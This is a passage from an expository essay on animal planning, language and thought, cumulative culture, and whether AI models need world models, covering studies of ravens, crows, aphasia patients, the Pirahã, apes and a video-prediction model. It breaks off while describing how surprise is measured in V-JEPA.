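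On the first trial, taking the stone leads to a box that has no value yet, so the value of taking the stone stays at 0. The box then leads to food, and its value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so some of the food's value passes back to the stone, and taking it is now worth 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24.

| Rewarded trials | Value of the box | Value of taking the stone |
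|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 4.43 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.75 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

After six trials, the animal values taking the stone more than taking the treat, even when the box is out of sight, so it shows self-control without imagining anything. A simpler learner, which values an action only by the reward that immediately follows, never learns to take the stone. Lind thinks researchers often reject associative explanations because they have considered only this simpler kind of learning.

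The same rule can explain why the delay mattered. When there was a delay, Lind points out, taking the stone from the tray led to nothing at first, and only taking it up again afterwards led to food. If a fruitless step and a rewarded one alternate, the value of taking the stone settles between about 2.7 and 3.3. Lind makes the probability of each choice proportional to e raised to its value, so an animal choosing between the stone and the treat would take the stone with probability

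e³·³ / (e³·³ + e²) ≈ 79 per cent.

Without the delay, every choice of the stone leads to food, so its value approaches 6 and the calculated probability of choosing it rises to 98 per cent. The ravens' choices of the stone rose from 74 to 100 per cent. The calculation ignores the useless objects, but it shows that an animal can be sensitive to a delay without thinking about how long it will last.

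In the full simulation, Lind ran 500 artificial animals through each study's training and tests, using the same settings throughout. They reproduced the main results, including the ravens' higher scores, which followed from the difference in training. However, the simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, perhaps because the real birds had long experience with people and objects. The simulated apes also carried the hook too often in the test where they had no task to use it on. Lind says that a larger penalty for carrying it would reduce the mismatch, but an adjustment made after seeing the result only weakly supports his account.

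Lind also had to guess some details, such as how much the ravens had learned about the useless objects. He concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of the two studies. This undermines the claim that the animals must have imagined the future, but doesn't show that they didn't. The model doesn't yet cover the experiments on jays, whose hoarding probably depends on inherited specialisations.

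Part of the dispute is about definitions. Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), replying to critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in an area where no inborn tendency helps it. Lind answers that his simulated animals meet this definition, although they can't picture different outcomes. Kabadayi accepts that the raven study showed a similarity to apes in behaviour, and that it would take more work to find out whether the underlying processes are similar.

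### Crows with three useful tools

Boeckle and colleagues designed an experiment in which an animal relying only on past reward would choose wrongly. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study, and researchers who favoured richer interpretations of animal behaviour. They registered their plans in advance.

The New Caledonian crows first learned to get food with three tools: a stick to extract it from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform and a hook to operate a dispenser. They then learned a sequence of events.

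1. A crow saw an apparatus with food in it for one minute.
2. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose one item from a tray holding all three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple.
3. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the apparatus with whatever it had chosen.

The training for this sequence always used the tube. When the tube held meat, which crows prefer to apple, the best choice was the stick. In other trials the tube held apple and the tray held meat, so the best choice was to take the meat and ignore the tools.

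In the test, the crows saw the platform in half the trials and the dispenser in the other half, so they needed the stone or the hook. A crow that chose the tool with the best recent record would have taken the stick every time and scored nothing. One that always took the stone would have scored five out of ten. The four crows that reached the test scored 9, 7, 7 and 3, while guessing would have averaged 2. The crows might have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, leaving only three options, but even then the three highest-scoring birds did better than chance.

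These results are good evidence that three crows used their memory of a particular apparatus to choose a tool. Lind's model, as he applied it to the ravens, can't explain this, because it gives each tool a single value regardless of what the animal saw earlier. A somewhat richer associative model might explain it. If a crow had learned that stones go with platforms, remembering a platform could make it want a stone five minutes later without any thought of going back. Boeckle and colleagues consider associative learning unlikely but don't rule it out. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches, to see whether the crow then takes the apple.

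Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, tested whether crows can plan several steps ahead. The crows had to take one tool to the correct apparatus to obtain a second tool, then use that one to get food. They couldn't see one stage from another, so they had to remember where things were. The review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the result as planning up to three steps ahead. This resembles the chain of predicted states in LeCun's design more closely than saving a single tool does. But animals can also learn a sequence without planning, as the value of the reward passes back to earlier steps, so the strength of the evidence for planning depends on how much of the sequence was new to the crows.

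### Stored values and world models

LeCun's planner uses its world model to predict what each action will lead to, while Lind's learner stores how well things have turned out and does not predict what will happen next. The two can behave identically while circumstances stay the same, but their behavior should differ when something changes.

Testing ravens with a destroyed box would be very informative because planning and Lind's model predict different choices. Suppose a raven that has had 35 rewarded trials watches someone smash the box. A planner with a good world model would predict that the stone is now useless and take the small treat at once. In Lind's model, the stone would still be worth 5.98. Each fruitless attempt would reduce its value by a fifth, so it would take five attempts to bring it below the treat's value of 2.

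Until animals pass tests like this, the ape and raven studies give only weak support to the claim that animals plan with a world model. The crow experiments give stronger support, but they tested very few birds. Premise 1 is better supported if "plan" only means preparing for the future in useful ways, since the animals clearly did that without language. But under that definition, their success doesn't show that a machine needs a world model to do the same.

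It also suggests that some impressive animal behaviour may be easier to build than it looks. Lind finds it odd that AI researchers credit this kind of learning with superhuman play at Go and chess while many animal researchers dismiss it as too simple. The board-game programs don't fit this argument well, because they also search through possible future moves, using the rules of the game as a perfect world model. A better example is the earlier program that learned to play many video games about as well as people, because it relied on learned values and did not search ahead.

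Learning values from rewards has a practical drawback, because the learner needs experience with the things it will use. The ravens practised with one kind of token 35 times before the test. A household robot might get that much practice with a cup in simulation, but it would still need a way to handle a broken cup or an unfamiliar cupboard without starting again.

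## How much human thought depends on language

Animals can prepare for the future without language. But the animal results don't show whether more abstract thinking, such as algebra, depends on words, because no animal has been seen doing algebra and nearly everyone who can do it also has language. To find out, researchers have tested people who lost their language and people who never fully acquired one.

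Arguments about language and thought often mix up three claims:

- **Language is necessary for thought.** Without words or grammar, a person could not have certain thoughts at all.
- **Language improves thought.** Words make some kinds of thinking easier or more accurate, but people could manage without them.
- **Language only communicates thought.** Other parts of the mind do the thinking, and language passes on the results.

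Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) point out in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that a child might need language to learn how to reason, even though an adult who has learned no longer needs it. Much of the seemingly conflicting evidence comes from people at different stages of life.

### Reasoning after losing language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. Fedorenko and her co-authors list many people with severe aphasia who could still solve mathematical problems, work out causes, find their way around and understand what someone else believed. If those kinds of thinking depended on language, these people should have lost them too.

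Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended the test to logic. They studied two men, S.A. and G.S., with extensive damage to the language areas of the brain. Both had great difficulty working out who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers showed them lists of numbers before and after a hidden rule had changed them, then asked them to apply the rule to new lists. For example, if [5, 7] became [7, 5, 7] and [6, 8] became [8, 6, 8], the rule might be to copy the last number to the front.

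S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. S.A. and G.S. scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard test of completing visual patterns, far above average for their ages. G.S. could also sketch some of the rules he had found.

Two people are enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason like this without normal language, but not to show that language never helps. The men scored so high on the pattern test that they may have been exceptional before their injuries, and they could have lost some ability without falling below average.

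They may also have kept some words. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, the most severe form, one of whom is apparently the same S.A. He could match words to pictures and recognise synonyms, and wrote the correct names for 24 of 60 pictures. The other, P.R., wrote only two. The evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that reasoning needs grammar than against the idea that it draws on word meanings, and Lupyan's argument is mostly about words.

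Studies of larger groups give less support to the idea that thought is independent of language. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, report that patients with worse language tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests, including one that involves sorting cards by a rule the patient has to discover. According to the review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, aphasia affected performance more on visual puzzles that required reasoning about relations than on those that patients could solve by matching patterns.

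Kean and her co-authors reply that the areas for language and reasoning lie close together, so one stroke can damage both. That would explain the correlation, but we would also expect the correlation if language helped people reason. A patient who reasons well without language is better evidence than the group studies about whether reasoning requires language, and the group studies don't establish how much language contributes when it is available.

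### The language network

Brain scans of healthy adults provide a separate test. The language network is a set of areas, mainly in the left hemisphere, that respond to the meaning and structure of sentences, whether people hear, read or see them signed. Kean and colleagues located it in each of 29 adults by comparing brain responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. For each reasoning task, 17 to 23 of them then did a harder and an easier version.

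| Comparison | Extra response in the language network (% change in signal) |
|---|---|
| Sentences, compared with made-up words | 1.55 |
| Discovering a rule, compared with applying it | 0.26 |
| Hard logical arguments, compared with easy ones | −0.04 |
| Hard visual patterns, compared with easy ones | 0.15 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. Some of the logical arguments were harder than others. Suppose that if a block is large, it isn't yellow. It is easy to conclude that a large block isn't yellow, and harder to conclude that a yellow block isn't large. The language network responded strongly to both arguments because people had to read them, but it didn't respond more strongly to the harder one. Discovering rules and solving visual patterns engaged the *multiple demand network*, which responds to many kinds of difficult task. The logical arguments also engaged areas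 outside these two networks.

Scans alone can mislead, because they may miss a brief contribution from the language network, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge, and because a response doesn't prove that the network is needed. When healthy people judge pictured events, their language network responds, although less than it does to sentences. Yet S.A. and P.R., whose language networks were damaged, did as well as healthy people on such a task.

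Lupyan and colleagues object that separate brain areas don't imply independent abilities. Vision has its own areas, but hearing a word can help someone see an object that would otherwise be invisible. In their view, language can shape how people think even if they don't think in language. This view is compatible with the scans and weaker than the claim Kean and colleagues tested.

Conversely, good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning, at least in humans. Fedorenko and colleagues note that people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have nearly normal language alongside an intellectual disability. Some people with brain damage also speak well but have trouble solving problems.

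Fedorenko and colleagues add that language looks designed for communication. Common words tend to be short, which saves effort. Many words are also ambiguous, which lets speakers reuse short words when the context makes the meaning clear, but would be strange in a private code for thinking. Language could suit communication and still help with thought, and even Fedorenko and colleagues, leading defenders of the view that thought is independent of language, don't claim that it is useful only for communication. They accept that people can reduce a picture of nine objects to the word "nine", though they add that the digit 9 would do as well.

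### Growing up without a language

The patients with aphasia can't show whether people need language to learn to reason. S.A. and G.S. lost language in their forties, after decades of learning through words, and Kean and colleagues say that their study doesn't address childhood. Brain scans suggest that the language network is separate from the reasoning areas by about age four, but by then children have been talking for years. Researchers know little about how the network changes between six months and three years, when children learn their first words.

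Some deaf children grow up with almost no language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them knows a sign language. Fedorenko and colleagues say that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and follow chains of causes, although some of these abilities develop late. That is good evidence that some complex thought doesn't require language. Language may still help people think, and the best-studied example is its role in understanding exact numbers.

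### Numbers without number words

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked Pirahã speakers to describe a set of thread spools as it grew or shrank. When the set grew, everyone used the word *hói* for a single spool, so it seemed to mean "one". When the set shrank from ten, some people used *hói* for as many as six.

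The researchers then put out some spools and asked people to put out the same number of balloons. Fourteen adults did the first four tasks and nine did the last.

| How the researchers presented the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
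| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

When the spools were hidden, errors grew in proportion to the number. The spread of answers was about 15 per cent of the average, so with eight spools a typical error would be

0.15 × 8 = 1.2 balloons.

People knew roughly, but not exactly, how many spools there were. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words don't create the idea of an exact quantity. In their view, the words are a technology for remembering quantities and comparing them across time and space.

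Success with the visible lines is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a person can put one balloon beside each spool without knowing the total. The result is also disputed. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon had found errors even with visible lines, which Frank and colleagues attribute partly to his use of batteries that could roll. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene was sceptical of the 2008 result and that Spelke raised possible biases in the experiment. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found errors with visible lines again, and suggested that earlier number lessons in the village tested in 2008 might explain its better scores. A review of the three studies, *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, concludes that language has a fundamental role in recognising exact quantities above three.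 All three studies found that people did badly when they had to remember the quantity, so that part of the conclusion is the most secure.

The Pirahã might also do badly because exact quantities matter little in their way of life. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) addressed this problem by testing deaf adults in Nicaragua who use homesign, gestures they have invented to communicate with their hearing families. The homesigners have jobs and use money but have no words for numbers.

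Four of them retold picture stories in which a number mattered, such as one about ten sheep in a pen, according to Gizmodo's *Without language numbers make no sense*. They held up exactly the right number of fingers for one to three things, but only roughly the right number for larger sets (Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow, 2013). Discover reported that they also couldn't reproduce a stack of chips after the researchers had covered it. They lived among people who count and handled money every day, but this apparently hadn't been enough to teach them exact numbers.

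But homesigners lack far more than number words. Most have had little schooling, and they can't learn from what other people say. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* found that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who acquired their first language late had trouble even with one to three objects. Infants and many animals can keep track of sets that small, so a lack of number words can't fully explain the children's difficulties.

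Adults with severe aphasia can understand that another person believes something false. But according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, homesigners don't acquire this understanding just by watching people interact. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that children learn about beliefs largely because people tell them what they think. If so, language helps build an ability that adults can later use without it. The homesigner finding doesn't show whether children need the grammar and vocabulary themselves or just the information they convey.

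### Whether language joins separate abilities

Spelke's proposal that language combines older core systems applies to navigation as well as exact number. The best-known test uses a rectangular room with one blue wall. Someone hides an object in a corner, and the participant turns around with eyes closed until disoriented. The shape of the room narrows the search to two diagonally opposite corners, for example those with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. The blue wall shows which of the two is correct. Toddlers often search both corners equally, as if they had noticed only the shape, but adults go to the correct one.

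In 1999 Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson asked adults to repeat recorded speech aloud during the task, which kept them from using language for anything else. These adults searched much as toddlers do. Adults who clapped along to a rhythm instead could still use the blue wall. On Spelke's account, a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" lets people combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall, and people who are busy repeating speech can't form one.

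Later work has weakened this conclusion. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that repeating speech had no such effect in a larger room, or when people knew the task in advance. A spatial task without words was at least as disruptive as repeating speech. Fish have learned to combine the colour of a wall with the shape of a tank, and Fedorenko and colleagues cite a study in which people with severe aphasia could still reorient themselves. Kean and colleagues add that repeating syllables or words often occupies the brain areas for hearing and producing speech, which are separate from the language network. The claim that combining shape and colour requires language therefore looks too strong, although a phrase may still help people notice or remember the combination.

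Hyde and colleagues note that children's spatial and numerical abilities also improve as they learn the relevant words. Learning the words could help, or both changes could result from growing older.

Chimpanzees provide evidence that symbols can aid thought without the rest of a language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes chimpanzees that had used tokens but had no language training. They did as well as Sarah, a language-trained chimpanzee, at judging relations between relations, such as whether two pairs of objects are alike because each is a matching pair. A simple label may therefore provide some of the benefits that people attribute to language.

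### Both sides of the AI dispute

People who doubt language-first AI can use the aphasia results to argue that thinking happens outside language, so a machine that learns only language will lack what thinking requires. Kean is more cautious. In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, she says the brain's separation of language from logic may help explain both the successes and the "characteristic failures" of language models. She and her co-authors, who include Tenenbaum, also cite work in which models reasoned much better when they translated a problem into formal logic and passed it to a separate solver, which supports the kind of divided design Tenenbaum favours.

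Supporters of language-first AI can point to the Pirahã and the homesigners. If people who never learn number words have trouble with exact numbers, language gives learners abstractions they seldom discover for themselves, and a machine might acquire them from language too.

Both arguments rest on treating a language model as a copy of something in the human brain. In people, areas outside the language network can handle arithmetic, but a model that learns only from text has no other areas to rely on. If its training text contains "17 × 23 =", it can predict the next piece well only by somehow arriving at 391. Training therefore favours any method that improves the model's predictions, including some that in a person would lie outside the language network. Lupyan and colleagues note that models develop specialised internal circuits, but argue that separate circuits for grammar and medical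 diagnosis wouldn't show that a model's diagnostic skill is independent of language.

The number studies don't apply directly to language models either, because children who learn number words already have a sense of quantity and objects to count. Developers also train recent models by trial and error, and these models write out long chains of reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that the models' effort matches people's when the task is to find the best explanation for something. But two systems can find the same problems hard for different reasons. People with aphasia can solve logic puzzles without speaking or writing, whereas these models usually do better when they reason in text first.

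Researchers could give a language model an artificial form of aphasia by finding and disabling the parts it needs for grammar, then test it on puzzles without words, such as the number lists that S.A. and G.S. solved. If the model still found the rules, its training alone would have produced a separation between language and reasoning like the one in the human brain. If it failed, its reasoning would depend on its language in a way that theirs apparently does not, though it might reason just as well when its grammar was intact.

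## What social learning and accumulated culture add to human intelligence

Children learn number words easily, though few people could invent them. The same goes for most of what adults know, from how to cook dried beans to how to prove a theorem. People acquire this knowledge by *social learning*, which means learning from what others do, say or make. If social learning explains most of the difference between people and apes, human intelligence depends less on a clever individual brain than on the ability to absorb what other people have worked out.

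### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two explanations of human intelligence. If humans simply have better brains, with more memory and faster learning, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, young children should be ahead on social tasks but roughly level with apes on physical ones. The researchers call the second explanation the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

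They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

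| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using someone's cue to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

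The totals fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis well, but the social total depends heavily on one task. It averages three scores, one of which comes entirely from solving a problem after a demonstration, which each participant tried only three times. The other two scores were 72 and 65 for the children and 57 and 40 for the chimpanzees. Averaging only those two gives 68.5 and 48.5, which reduces the children's lead from 38 points to 20. The children were still clearly ahead, but the largest difference was in learning from a demonstration.

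Although children and chimpanzees scored equally overall on physical tasks, chimpanzees were much better at using a stick, and children were better at inferring where a reward was from a noise or from the shape of its cover. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. This would be closer to the reasoning about unseen forces that Povinelli thinks apes lack.

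*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged two to four. Two-year-old children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but four-year-old children were ahead of four-year-old apes, who did no better than younger apes. We would expect this if children use their social skills to learn about the physical world from other people, but brain maturation between two and four could also explain it.

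The tasks may also be too crude to detect differences in how well species understand objects. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. If the tasks can't distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and children are weaker evidence that their physical understanding is the same.

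### Whether the tests were fair

The primatologist Frans de Waal objected in *Fair Testing of Apes* (2007) that the comparison favoured the children because only they were tested by a member of their own species. He allowed that this might matter little on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues had already addressed this concern in their paper, noting that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species, and that the apes in the new study approached unfamiliar people and objects more boldly than the children did.

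Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list several other differences between the two groups. The apes were in cages, and they were between three and twenty-one years old, while the children were two. Most importantly, the children had spent their lives among people who pointed at things and handed them objects. In an earlier experiment on using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, children did better than apes on average, but two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Two animals are a very small sample, but their success suggests that some of the apes' low scores reflect their upbringing.

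Other experiments have tested whether unfair conditions explain the difference in copying between apes and children. Kalan and Tennie (2026) explain in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* that apes still didn't copy actions when the demonstrator was another ape, and that children kept copying when researchers tested them behind bars. These results make it less likely that test conditions explain the children's large lead in learning from demonstrations. They don't settle the dispute about pointing, because a child has far more practice with pointing than a typical ape.

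### The ratchet

Social learning can help people improve existing skills as well as spread them. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge that people improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone. Tomasello compares the process to a ratchet, which turns forwards but can't slip back. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improved version, and the next inventor starts from there.

A simple calculation shows why reliable copying matters so much. Suppose that a group makes one improvement in each generation, and that each existing improvement has a probability p of surviving into the next. The number of improvements stops growing when losses balance gains, at

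1 / (1 − p).

The group will have only two improvements if p is 0.5, but ten if p is 0.9 and a hundred if p is 0.99, although its members are no more inventive. Lewis and Laland (2012) reach the same general conclusion in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, using a fuller analysis that treats new inventions separately from refinements of old ones.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates the importance of accumulated knowledge with explorers who died where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not prepare it the same way. Badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1, so the men grew weaker even when they had plenty of the fern, and both died. Their companion John King survived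 because the Yandruwandha took him in. In the 1840s all 129 men of John Franklin's Arctic expedition died after ice trapped their ships near King William Island, where Inuit had lived for centuries.

Burke, Wills and Franklin's crew were intelligent adults who understood how objects behave and badly needed food, but general cleverness and intuitive physics weren't enough to save them. Burke and Wills were already exhausted, though, and Franklin's crew was far larger than the groups in which Inuit usually hunted, so the examples show that survival skills are hard to invent in an emergency, not that an individual could never invent them. They also show that culture gives people practical skills as well as science, so we can't assume that animals share everything people know about the physical world.

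### A puzzle box with three levels

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested whether a ratchet would operate in groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children. Each group had a puzzle box with three levels. Each level required a longer sequence of actions than the last and gave a better reward, so a group could build on its first solution.

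Only the children succeeded at the higher levels. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the children often taught one another, imitated one another and shared, but the researchers did not see the chimpanzees or monkeys do this. Dean and colleagues concluded that these abilities, together with spoken instruction, made cumulative culture possible.

The experiment shows a large difference in what the groups achieved, but it doesn't establish the cause. The children had all these abilities at once, and children who got more help may also have been quicker learners. A later re-examination, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, has the subtitle "case not closed". In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner said that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in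 other species if it exists, but that the results don't show chimpanzees lack it completely.

Chimpanzees may also fail to improve their methods because they are content with the ones they have. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees practised a laborious way of opening a box and then watched another chimpanzee use a more efficient one. Few switched while the old method still worked. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that had watched the other chimpanzee switched. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) found in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* that most children who had learned an inefficient method switched to a better one after seeing it. The chimpanzees could evidently learn the better method, so part of the difference between them and children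 may be motivation.

### Learning what no animal had invented

Two experiments published in 2024 challenge many researchers' view that only humans can learn from others a skill they could not discover for themselves.

For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one. The bee got no reward until the second push, which gave access to sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for a total of 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab.

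Fifteen untrained bees then foraged beside a trained one for up to 13 hours. Five of them learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first step. All five had watched partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Another five bees had partners that made two separate pushes, and none of them learned to open it. The successful bees may therefore have learned something more like a single movement than a plan with two steps.

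van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed food. To operate it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push the drawer back. Over three months, none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill.

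Who watched whom helped predict the order in which the chimpanzees learned, which is good evidence that they were learning from one another. But watching was not always enough. One chimpanzee, Rachel, succeeded after seeing nine demonstrations, while another, Renate, saw 406 and never did.

These results count against the hypothesis that each ape reinvents its group's habits rather than copying techniques, and that other apes only draw its attention to the right place or object. But three months of failure doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could have found the solution. Other evidence is mixed. Captive apes have invented nut-cracking without seeing it done, but a group of wild chimpanzees failed to invent it in more than a year, even though researchers provided stones and nuts.

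Neither of the 2024 experiments demonstrated a full ratchet, because humans designed the solutions and trained the first animals to use them, and no animal had to improve on what it had learned. An experiment with homing pigeons came closer, because pairs found more efficient routes when researchers repeatedly replaced one bird with a newcomer than when the pair stayed the same. The routes improved without language or teaching, but Bridges and colleagues note that a single pigeon could in theory have found the same routes.

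### Open-ended culture

Because of evidence like this, Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, reject the idea that accumulation and faithful copying are uniquely human. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. It also reports evidence that chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands and perhaps millions of years. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that chimpanzee techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey built up in stages. Nobody observed those stages, so he infers them from differences between groups living today.

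Morgan and Feldman think that human culture is special because it is open-ended. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, animal cultures affect only a few kinds of behaviour, such as courtship and feeding, whereas human cultures cover a huge and growing range of activities. Open-endedness has more to do with general intelligence than the ratchet does, because a species that kept improving a single tool would still be a specialist. But calling human culture open-ended doesn't explain what allows people to keep adding new kinds of activity.

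### Language, teaching, imitation and group size

Language is a plausible explanation for how human culture accumulates, because people can use it to pass on feelings, recipes and scientific findings, including information about things that aren't present. People can learn to tie a knot by imitation, but they would find it very hard to learn that a plant is poisonous only in spring without being told. Teaching can work without words, as when an expert slows down a movement, but many of the most useful lessons are verbal explanations.

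Lupyan and colleagues add that a shared vocabulary gives everyone in a community the same categories, which they can combine in new ways. They think human intelligence owes more to language and other parts of culture than to the power of individual minds. The bees and chimpanzees show that animals can pass on difficult skills without language, so the distinctive contribution of language is probably that it widens the range of what people can pass on.

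Group size matters for a different reason. If one young person tries to learn a skill and has a 50 per cent chance of success, the group has a 50 per cent chance of losing it. If five people try independently, the chance that they all fail is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent.

A larger group also has more potential inventors. Henrich argues that Tasmanians lost complex tools because rising seas cut their small population off from mainland Australia, although other researchers dispute this explanation. Group size could therefore affect how much knowledge a group accumulates, even if people in every group are equally intelligent and speak equally rich languages.

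The comparison of children with chimpanzees can't separate these causes, because even the toddlers in the study by Herrmann and colleagues had been talking for about a year. Researchers could separate them more clearly by giving groups of adults a task that allows repeated improvement. Some groups could talk, others could only demonstrate, and others could see only the finished product. Each condition would include small and large groups.

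### Large models as cultural technologies

A language model learns from the written record of accumulated culture. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors argue that we should think of large models as "powerful new cultural technologies", like writing, print and libraries, which make it easier to use what other people know. On this view, it makes no more sense to ask whether a model is cleverer than a child than to ask whether a library is cleverer than a child.

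Gopnik and her co-authors distinguish passing on knowledge from finding out what is true. A learner can pass on a belief by imitating other people, but innovation requires contact with a changing world. Studying what language models can and can't do might therefore show which human abilities a learner can get from culture alone.

One of their experiments tested whether children, adults and models could find a new use for an object. The task might be to draw a circle without a pair of compasses, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object usually associated with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to draw around. Children and adults usually chose the useful object, while the models tended to do worse. The models did better when asked which objects belong together.

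These results fit the view that the models of that time had learned which things people mention together better than what those things can do. But those models are now old, and they worked from words alone. A newer model could have been trained on text about the teapot, so a fair test of it would need new problems.

Recent mathematical results are a more serious challenge to the claim that large models only transmit knowledge. Wang and colleagues rated the latest systems highly because of breakthroughs on long-standing open problems. An open problem has no known solution to transmit, so a model that helps solve one must contribute something new. The solution may only combine known techniques, but so does much human innovation. At least in mathematics, models can contribute to discovery, so a library is no longer a good comparison.

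A model that practises mathematics by trial and error, using a program such as Lean to check its proofs, gets feedback from something other than human opinion, much as a child does when a tower of blocks falls down. This supports a weaker version of Gopnik's argument, that discovery needs some independent test of what is true. The test doesn't have to be physical, although in engineering or medicine it often does.

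Lupyan and colleagues also point out that both people and language models depend on countless other people's intellectual work. Depending on this work therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacks intelligence. The important question is whether the model can add to what it has learned and whether others can build on what it adds.

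## Whether AI models understand basic physics

As the second premise of the argument about AI states, human writing leaves out much of what infants know before they can talk, so a model that learns from it may lack that knowledge. Verbal answers are a poor test of this knowledge, so researchers have shown models videos of possible and impossible events, as psychologists did with infants.

### Measuring surprise in a video model

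Infants look longer at events that surprise them. In a model that predicts video, a large prediction error can serve as a similar sign of surprise. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, applied this idea in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* to V-JEPA, a network that uses LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture. V-JEPA learns by predicting an abstract description of hidden parts of a video, without labels marking events as possible or impossible.

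The test has five steps.

1. An encoder turns a few frames of a clip into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. A predictor uses this list to predict the representation of the next few frames.
3. A second encoder turns the frames that really come next into a representation.
4. The researchers measure the distance between the predicted and the actual representation.
5. They repeat this throughout the clip and take the average.

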